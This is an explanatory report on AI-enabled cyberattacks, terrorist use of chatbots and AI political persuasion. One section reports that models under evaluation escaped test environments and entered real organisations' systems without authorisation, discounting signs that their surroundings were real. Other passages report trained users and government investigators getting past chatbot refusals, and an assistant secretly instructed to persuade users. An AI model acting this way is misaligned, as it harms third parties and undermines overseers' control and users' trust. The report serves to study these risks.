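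The NCSC's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Such attacks need not be catastrophic. A thief may take a power company's billing records without affecting its supply, and a blackout is likely to kill very many people only if the attacker keeps engineers from restoring power for days. The successful runs on Cooling Tower are relevant to this risk, but AISI's older simulations had no defenders trying to restore the system.

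### What limits the damage

The simplest way to limit the harm is patching, or installing fixes for known flaws. AI has helped by speeding up the search for flaws. The NCSC's head said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects nobody until it is installed, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days.

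AI also helps defenders. In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to search a copy of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems the models found. The security company Palo Alto Networks told Anthropic's programme that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. Tidy reports in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* that the head of the NCSC has called such tools a potential "net positive" for security.

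For now, though, the NCSC thinks AI helps attackers more. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is partly because defenders have more to lose from mistakes. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets its own agent shut down suspicious machines may lose the use of its scanners. AI defence is also likely to benefit some organisations more than others. The NCSC had earlier forecast a divide by 2027 between organisations that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not.

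When prevention fails, recovery determines how long the damage lasts. In July, CISA and allied agencies published advice on how operators can cut essential equipment off from other networks during an attack and keep services running (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*). Backups and manual controls serve the same purpose, and none of these measures depends on knowing whether the attacker used AI.

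Attackers' motives also limit the harm. Criminals who want a ransom need victims who can pay, and spies usually prefer to stay unnoticed. The states most capable of a large attack have to fear retaliation. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI makes hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. But cheap, capable models may reach people who want mass disruption and have lacked the skill to cause it. Motive also offers little protection in a war, or against an attack that spreads further than its maker intended.

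### What 2026 did to the sceptics' case

Many experts initially suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. Others pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which seemed about as capable, without a disaster. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

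The sceptics were partly right about finding flaws, which older models already did well, but their doubts about exploitation have held up badly. Epoch AI's index supported Anthropic's claim in June, and Zero Energy weakened the objection that models succeed only against networks with planted weaknesses. The argument that no wave of attacks had followed was sound until the autumn, but the NCSC's statement and the American warnings have since made it out of date.

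The sceptics' best remaining argument is that AI attackers are mostly doing familiar things. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, and that the new tools gave attackers nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. On this view, neglected maintenance is a greater danger than frontier models. A town council, for example, may gain more from closing unused connections and installing updates promptly than from another test of a model's hacking skill.

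The NCSC's finding covers only attacks that the agency knows about. The current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so a stealthier group could be missing from the evidence. The finding also describes attackers who mostly used cheap models, not the kind that solved Zero Energy. Advice that would work if everybody followed it doesn't protect the many organisations that have ignored it for years. AI makes that neglect more dangerous because an agent can cheaply check thousands of systems for an old weakness.

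### When models under test entered real systems

In summer 2026, tests of AI models' hacking abilities themselves caused harm. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, usually by basic means. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

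In Anthropic's cases, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth case, but a wider search of 481 million found no others. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

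AISI also had an incident of its own. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet with the model's hacking safeguards off, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without the testers' authorisation.

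These cases connect hacking with loss of control, because no criminal was directing the models. Claude was pursuing tasks that testers had set, so the cases are not evidence that a model wanted to escape human control. But they show that a model can cause a real break-in when its developer misjudges where a test ends and the model ignores signs of the mistake. In such an accident, a model that can get through a hardened network could do much more damage before anyone noticed than one that can break into only the weakest systems.

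## How much AI helps terrorists

Most cyberattacks waste their victims' time and lose them money, but few kill anyone. Terrorists usually mean to kill, and some attackers have used chatbots to help plan their attacks. There is now strong evidence that extremists use AI and that many models will assist them. There is much less evidence on how many attacks would have failed, or done less harm, without AI.

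### What counts as help

The harm terrorists do depends on how many attacks they attempt, what share succeed and how much damage each success does. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses these three quantities to assess catastrophic terrorism. AI could raise any of them, and small increases multiply. For example, if extremists attempt 100 attacks in a year, 10% succeed and each success kills five people, 50 people die. If AI raises the success rate to 12% and the deaths per successful attack to six, 72 people die, which is 44% more.

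AI can also help police catch plotters, because commercial services keep records of conversations. If warnings from AI companies let police stop a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the toll in this example falls to 48. The public would then be slightly safer than without AI, even though AI had helped plotters a good deal.

Uplift is narrower than either of these effects. To measure it, Tech Against Terrorism uses software to run web searches equivalent to a request, collects what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and grades how much more the model's answer offers. Adam Hadley, the organisation's founder, says graders must also check the accuracy of answers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, because a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

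Using a competent searcher as the baseline affects the score. A person who searches badly or gives up early may gain more from a chatbot than the score suggests, while a trained engineer may gain nothing. Because the method compares two pieces of text, it also cannot show whether a reader could get the materials, keep the plan secret and carry it out.

### What former Boko Haram members described

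Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram is the most detailed evidence on AI use inside an active terrorist group. She held 57 face-to-face interviews, which she dates to summer 2025 and early 2026, with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. The University of Cambridge published her report on 10 July 2026. Former fighters rarely talk about such things, but she told a reporter that she gained their trust through almost a decade of work on the group, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

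Earlier research relied mostly on what extremists post online, so it mainly found AI being used for propaganda. Juelich's interviewees described AI as part of the fighting. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that members of both main factions used chatbots to identify captured military equipment, troubleshoot weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

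Both factions had set up special units to run these tools. Ordinary fighters generally could not use a chatbot themselves. They gave their questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who put them to the model and passed on the answers. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Contacts outside Nigeria helped manage accounts and pay for subscriptions. A group organised like this keeps its knowledge of AI even if it loses the people who first learned to use it.

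The interviewees said chatbots sometimes refused their requests, but trained users could get past the refusals. Some of what they asked for was general information that many people need for harmless reasons. Juelich did not test whether the same people could get past the latest safeguards, and much of her evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced. The newer models may have better safeguards, but they are also more capable.

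Juelich does not claim to have measured whether Boko Haram killed more people because of AI, and she does not claim that AI made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. Boko Haram had killed many thousands of people before ChatGPT existed, so most of its attacks would presumably have happened anyway. Any effect is more likely to be on how well the group fights. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One recalled that the group had sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough.

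A good officer or the foreign trainers already in the camps could have given that advice. Enthusiasts may also credit a tool with improvements that came from practice. The testimony is therefore strong evidence that a large terrorist group valued AI enough to pay for it, train people in it and restrict access to it. It is weaker evidence that AI caused extra deaths, though the accounts of stronger explosives, if correct, describe that kind of harm.

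### What 27 models answered

For its benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist use of AI. Each prompt was a single question in English, and testers did not try again after a refusal. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a tester who checked only for refusal wording would have counted these answers as safe.

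About a third of all answers gave usable help beyond what an ordinary web search offers. Since 43% were not full refusals, roughly one answer in ten must have complied at least partly without being much more useful than a search. The one-third figure is a share of answers, not of chatbots, although DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) introduces it as "about one-third of AI chatbots might help". Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while two open-weight models without their original safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

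Those two altered models don't explain the overall result. If every model received the same number of prompts, and every answer from those two gave usable uplift, more than a quarter of the other 25 models' answers would still have done so. But 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, and the average counts an obscure model as much as one with hundreds of millions of users, so it is a poor guide to what a typical chatbot user would get.

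The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. The low figure for edged weapons probably matters least, because a knife attack requires almost no information. The chemical figure is more worrying, since every major developer's safety framework lists chemical weapons. The models also complied with between 17% and 42% of requests with the same technical content, depending on the user's stated purpose.

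Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor. That is fair in that a real plotter can ask again, as Boko Haram's trained users did. The average is less clearly a floor, because the first run covered only 26 of 151 kinds of misuse, and a test with more questions about explosives would have produced more refusals. The results are better for showing where safeguards are weak than for estimating how often extremists get help.

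Of the evidence on conventional attacks, this benchmark comes closest to measuring what AI adds, because it grades each answer against a web search. But nobody tried to carry out anything the models described, so the benchmark cannot show how many of the useful answers would have made an attack more likely or more deadly.

### The government's covert tests

GAO, the congressional audit office, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most popular chatbots, in spring 2026 and released its findings on 18 November. GAO covered fewer cases than Tech Against Terrorism but pursued each one much further. It randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, with a target, a time and a method.

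GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, but it did not build anything. The experts included the commander of a city bomb squad, according to ABC News. These checks are stricter than grading an answer on paper, because a plan can read well and still be useless.

The investigators found that the information "wasn't new", but GAO says the chatbots put together in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. If uplift means only facts that nobody could find elsewhere, GAO found little. But faster preparation could allow some attacks that would otherwise have collapsed, because a plotter who needs months may lose interest, confide in somebody or attract police attention.

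The estimate of time saved is one of the weaker parts of the evidence. GAO's summary describes no second team that did the same job with only a search engine, and investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. The investigators were also professionals, and an inexperienced attacker might get less from the same chatbot or might not recognise a mistake in the plan. GAO says the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience.

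Safeguards responded in every test by refusing, removing material or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them each time. A real plotter who triggered them might have left a trail the company could follow. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so the published results don't show whether any company did better than the others.

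### Who the seventy dead were

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker records real incidents rather than test results. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant". These cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The July announcement does not separate terrorism from other mass violence.

Five well-known cases show how mixed such a total can be. The table draws on accounts from DW, GNET (a research network that studies extremism and technology) and Byman and Subrahmanian's paper for CSIS. The last column gives any terrorist link or political aim they mention.

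| Case | Reported use of AI | Terrorist link or political aim |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025: a man dies by suicide in an explosion | Planning | None mentioned |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: a 16-year-old stabs classmates | Preparation and writing a manifesto | A manifesto, but no group |
| New York, June 2025: police arrest a man over a bomb thrown onto subway tracks | He said that AI helped him make it | None mentioned |
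| Delhi, November 2025: a bombing | Investigators say that the main suspect consulted ChatGPT and YouTube about making a device | Al-Qaeda's South Asian branch |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026: an 18-year-old commits a mass school shooting | Violent conversations with ChatGPT, allegedly including planning | None mentioned |

On this evidence, only the Delhi bombing is clearly terrorism. These five cases are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the tracker's cases are terrorism, but they are enough reason not to attribute all 70 of its deaths to AI-assisted terrorism. A few large attacks can also make up much of a total this small. The Delhi bombing and the Tumbler Ridge shooting together killed more than 20 people, so if the tracker includes both, they account for more than a quarter of its deaths.

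A link to AI also doesn't show that AI caused an attack. The boy in Pirkkala needed a knife and the killer in Tumbler Ridge needed a gun, which chatbots did not supply. The Delhi suspect reportedly learned from YouTube as well as ChatGPT, so removing the chatbot might have changed little. GNET says AI's specific effect is hard to determine in the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases.

Such cases rose sharply in 2025, according to research by Broekaert and Webber, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Some of that rise would have happened even if chatbots were useless to attackers, because more than a billion people now use AI and attackers ask it questions for the same reasons other people do. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks that involve AI, but not necessarily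 more attacks.

To find out whether AI makes plots more dangerous, researchers would have to compare plots involving AI with similar ones that didn't, but the tracker includes only those involving AI. It probably also misses some of these, since security agencies often don't release suspects' chat records and failed plots attract less notice than deadly ones. For example, Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

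Tumbler Ridge raises the separate question of whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that OpenAI's safety team had recommended warning the local police about the shooter, but the company did not. British Columbia has said it will sue OpenAI over this. If a warning would have stopped the shooting, the deaths reflect a failure of OpenAI's procedures for reporting threats, even if ChatGPT gave the shooter no useful information.

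### Chatbots and radicalisation

Most of this evidence concerns people who had already decided to attack, but a chatbot may also affect the decision itself. Jaswant Singh Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. A court convicted him of treason, not terrorism, so a count of terrorism convictions would leave out the best-known British case.

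Chatbots can have this effect even when their designers aren't extremists. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports the views of people who work on keeping online services safe. One of them described chatbots that gave the equivalent of "Follow your dreams" to users who said they wanted to do something violent. The chatbots had encouraged these users to carry out attacks simply because their makers had built them to be supportive.

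Extremists have long sought this kind of encouragement from people. In the past decade, Islamic State members in war zones coached sympathisers abroad through messaging apps. Terrorism researchers call these coaches virtual planners. Dass does not think AI has replaced them, but he says lone attackers now turn to chatbots for some of the same support. Hadley similarly distinguishes finding a bomb-making manual from having "a bomb-making coach", which, unlike a manual, can answer doubts and keep somebody interested for months.

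The evidence that chatbots turn people into terrorists is thin. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, by Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, describes radicalisation as a messy process that depends heavily on other people, and finds no research showing how anyone could automate it. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. She thinks it may speed up the process for people who are already radicalising, by validating their grievances.

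Those two positions are compatible, but the difference matters for prevention. If AI mostly speeds up people who are already committed, fewer of them will have time to change their minds, and relatives and teachers will have less time to notice. Byman and Subrahmanian think radicalisation is perhaps the most socially significant way AI will affect terrorism. They also point out that most isolated people never become terrorists, whatever they read or talk to.

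Chail's case shows how hard it is to separate these effects. His chatbot did not tell him to stop, as a friend might have, but some friends would have encouraged him too. Better evidence would come from testing how chatbots respond over long conversations with a user drifting towards violence. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark that does this with simulated conversations.

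### Efficiency or transformation

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin published the best-developed sceptical argument in May 2026. They argue that generative AI mostly makes terrorists' existing work more efficient, rather than letting them do things they could not do before. For example, a chatbot can research a target faster than a person can, but it relies largely on information that was already online. Terrorists also tend to prefer cheap, reliable methods to novel ones. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

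Glazzard and colleagues are equally doubtful that AI will help much with propaganda. It lets extremists produce far more, but everybody else can produce more material too, and readers have no more attention to give. In religious movements, followers who revere scripture and scholars may also not respect a message that a machine wrote. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise researchers' habit of assuming that extremists adopt every new technology quickly and skilfully.

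Juelich's study came out two months after the sceptics' article and weakens part of it. Glazzard and colleagues had thought that patchy internet access would limit the use of AI in some of the countries with the worst terrorism, such as Chad, where only 13% of people were online in 2025. Boko Haram's arrangement shows that a few people with laptops can serve a whole faction. Religious scruples did not put the group off either. One former commander told Juelich that God had helped them "and so will AI". But the sceptics' main claim still holds, because most of the gains her interviewees described were improvements in things Boko Haram already did.

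AI can still lead to deaths by making terrorists more efficient. Byman and Subrahmanian expect it to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, and they note that small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a threat or where a capable group, such as Boko Haram, already attacks often. But they also emphasise that untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, which a chatbot cannot remove.

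Hadley accepts most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, that terrorists' preference for ordinary tools makes open-weight models without their safeguards more dangerous. He argues that if terrorists favour tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, such a model is close to ideal for them.

Hadley's argument is strongest on detection. The public learned of many AI-assisted plots from court files and companies' own records, and no company could have warned the police about conversations on a private machine. He is less convincing on simplicity. Boko Haram's members used mainstream commercial products, apparently because these worked well enough, and a phone app is easier to use than a model that somebody has to install and run. Altered models can also perform worse than the originals, and the largest are too big to run on home hardware. Hadley calls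 their size a logistical obstacle that disappears once somebody offers such a model as an online service.

The two sides also disagree about where money and attention should go. Hadley wants developers to test for terrorism as a separate category, which no major company's framework or official testing programme currently does. Glazzard and colleagues, who study terrorism professionally, warn that spending on AI-enabled terrorism leaves less money for other counterterrorism work. They also think that hostile states and criminal networks could do far more damage through AI-enabled cyberattacks, and that those risks deserve more resources.

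### Chemical and biological attacks

The documented cases so far are overwhelmingly conventional. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to weapons that kill on a large scale, but they described using AI only for conventional fighting. In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst urges AI companies to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN weapons and to hire terrorism experts. He warns that a major attack could otherwise lead to heavy-handed regulation.

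Companies concentrate on biological and chemical weapons because a single successful attack could kill so many people. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in ten thousand, the expected toll would rise by 100 deaths a year, which is more deaths than Tech Against Terrorism's tracker appears to have recorded in total. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is invented, and no study can establish the true one, so experts who agree on most of the facts still disagree about how much attention this danger deserves.

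A good test of biological uplift would give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, let only one group use a model, and compare how far each got. Tests of written answers are easier to run but less informative. Hadley says that 15 of the 27 models in his benchmark gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources on CBRN weapons or explosives. That figure combines biological weapons with explosives, and his detailed example concerns explosives, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons. Ackerman, Peterson and colleagues (2025) piloted a benchmark specifically for bacterial threats, which at least avoids this mixing.

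Byman and Subrahmanian cite assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Novices who follow a protocol without success usually need someone experienced to explain what went wrong, so a model that can do this supplies some of the practical knowledge they lack even when they have written instructions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* rates AI-assisted planning as likely to make catastrophic terrorism more successful and is particularly concerned with biological attacks, but with only moderate confidence. The rating is a judgement and does not come from a trial.

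Considerable barriers remain. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid infecting himself. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious ability to use them. Byman and Subrahmanian add that most terrorist groups have shown little interest in very large biological attacks, partly because these could kill their own supporters. The two writers worry more about cults and about individuals who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose.

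Planners who picture only a lone attacker releasing a virus would prepare for too narrow a threat. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to use anthrax, a bacterium, had many scientists and engineers. A group like that already has some of the skills a lone novice lacks, so an AI model would help it with different tasks. Testing only how much a model helps beginners could miss how much it helps a half-competent team.

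Nobody has yet carried out a major AI-enabled attack of this kind. In a paper published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Juelich and others tried to describe how the first one might happen. They examine how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute, set out two hypothetical scenarios, and end with nine predictions about the attack that future events could prove wrong. This is more useful than a general warning, because a government can act on a named mistake before an attack, and readers can check afterwards whether the paper was right about the danger. The predictions cover attacks that use hacking, germs or chemicals, but not the guns and ordinary bombs that terrorists mostly use. Even if all nine came true, they would not show how much AI adds to the attacks that already happen.

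## How much AI disinformation and persuasion change minds

Extremist propaganda is a small part of a wider worry that AI will let governments, political campaigns and fraudsters fill public debate with convincing falsehoods. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because of that worry. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that such technology was cutting the cost of disinformation campaigns and listed four feared misuses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing.

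OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The first public version was about 8% of the size of the full one. OpenAI released a larger version in May, partly because it believed many others could already build something similar. Selected research institutions studied the full model, and in November OpenAI published it, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI concluded that staged release was worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review.

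GPT-2 was a weak test of the forecast. It often needed several tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Much better text, image and voice generators were widely available by 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections.

### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

Researchers who looked for AI fakes in those elections found fewer than many people had predicted. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 AI-made items that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half had no deceptive purpose, and people could have made similar versions of the rest cheaply without AI. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around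 major elections that year.

Covert campaigns did not seem to gain much from AI either. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five campaigns that had used its models. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a campaign that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (one that provokes violence or a change of policy). Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator who devised the scale, said that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

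Many commentators concluded that the danger had been overstated. The counts support the claim that few known AI fakes spread widely. They are weaker evidence about beliefs, because nobody measured whether the fakes that did spread changed anyone's mind, and researchers cannot easily count what people share in private messages. The counts also mostly cover images, recordings and posts, rather than chatbots that argue with one person at a time. The strongest evidence of persuasion since then involves these chatbots.

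### Production, exposure and belief

AI could make false content cheaper to produce without changing public opinion, since people also have to see the content and then believe it or act on it. In January 2024, for example, a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The man who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. It reached voters through automated calling, an old technology. Nobody knows how many stayed home because of the call, but Biden won easily.

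It is well established that AI makes false content cheaper to produce. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how many people see that content and whether they believe it. Experiments mainly address belief, because researchers pay participants to read AI output or talk to the AI.

### How persuasive chatbots are in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

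The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a scale of agreement, which does not mean that 9.4% of people switched sides. A combination of the most persuasive settings would move it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. In a follow-up after one month, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained.

Using personal information to tailor arguments to each person added less than one point to AI's persuasive effect, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but it made the models less accurate. In the most persuasive settings, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The errors appear to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

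Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small open-weight model moved opinion by about 9 points instead of 6. That matched a much larger commercial model, so a propagandist would not need a commercial service.

Voters' choice of candidate seems harder to shift than their views on policy. In a *Nature* study published in December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections. The chatbots moved voters by around 10 points out of 100 in Canada and Poland. In the 2024 US presidential race, a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points, and one favouring Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by less than 2.

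### Debaters, petitions and donations

Newer experiments compare AI with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, while AI models moved it by about 14.

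The models' advantage came mostly from speed. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

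In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign that used such conversations would therefore have to hold them shortly before a vote or keep repeating them.

Opinions matter more when people act on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 participants in total. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

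The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's ability to get a party's own supporters to vote. But persuading somebody to go to a polling station may be much harder than persuading them to sign a petition, which takes a minute.

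Some safety tests are even further removed from voters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, measured how well AI models could change the opinions of other AI models. Such tests are easy to repeat, but a model whose answers change readily may be a poor substitute for a person with lifelong loyalties.

### Why the effects shrink in ordinary use

All the experiments with human participants had paid people to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly told the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government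 payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unaltered assistant throughout, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers differ.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
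|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Range of uncertainty for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical amount of text about the policy, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

Hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten participants never saw the assistant mention it, even after Velez and colleagues added suggested topics and an economics story to the home page to create more openings. Passing remarks in a chat about household bills were also much weaker than ten minutes of argument. Among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

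Participants with the altered assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that altered its assistant more strongly would probably change more minds, but it would also be easier to catch and would risk losing customers.

The study probably overstates the effect of hidden persuasion in some ways, because the researchers chose a policy on which few Americans have fixed views and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. It probably understates the effect in others, because the researchers only changed the assistant's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade or give it slanted sources.

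People seldom start the kind of political conversation with a chatbot that the other experiments set up. In late September 2026, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in one in 10,000 the user asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Even one in 10,000 could amount to many voters, because so many people use chatbots.

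Suppose that 10 million people vote in an election, 2% of them have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, and 5% of those people switch from candidate A to candidate B. Those 10,000 voters would change the gap between the candidates by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. This would decide a very close election but make no difference in most. If chatbots also moved 10,000 voters from B to A, the effects would cancel out.

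### What influence campaigns achieved in 2026

Evidence from real campaigns also suggests that distribution matters more than production. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts OpenAI had banned. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, summarises both campaigns.

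The Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They set up a fake research centre and hired local people, who wrote much of its material themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

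The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and the pitches to editors, and to write batches of social media comments. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

In both cases, AI helped with the writing, but the operation reached its audience by other means, such as an editor accepting an article. OpenAI found that false stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI thought that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In June 2026, OpenAI also reported that Chinese accounts had tried to stir up anger about data centres and electricity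 prices, but it found no sign that they had reached a large audience. In August, it described a Russian site of copied academic work that had "relatively small audiences".

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI can investigate only operators who use its products, so a careful group using an open-weight model would not appear in its reports. Second, likes and views measure attention, and official denials show that a claim had become prominent, but none of these shows how many people believed it.

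### AI-made advertising in the US midterms

Political campaigns do not have the distribution problem, because they can buy an audience. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads. The comparison with 2024 implies spending of only about $60,000 that year, so some of the increase may come from more thorough tracking.

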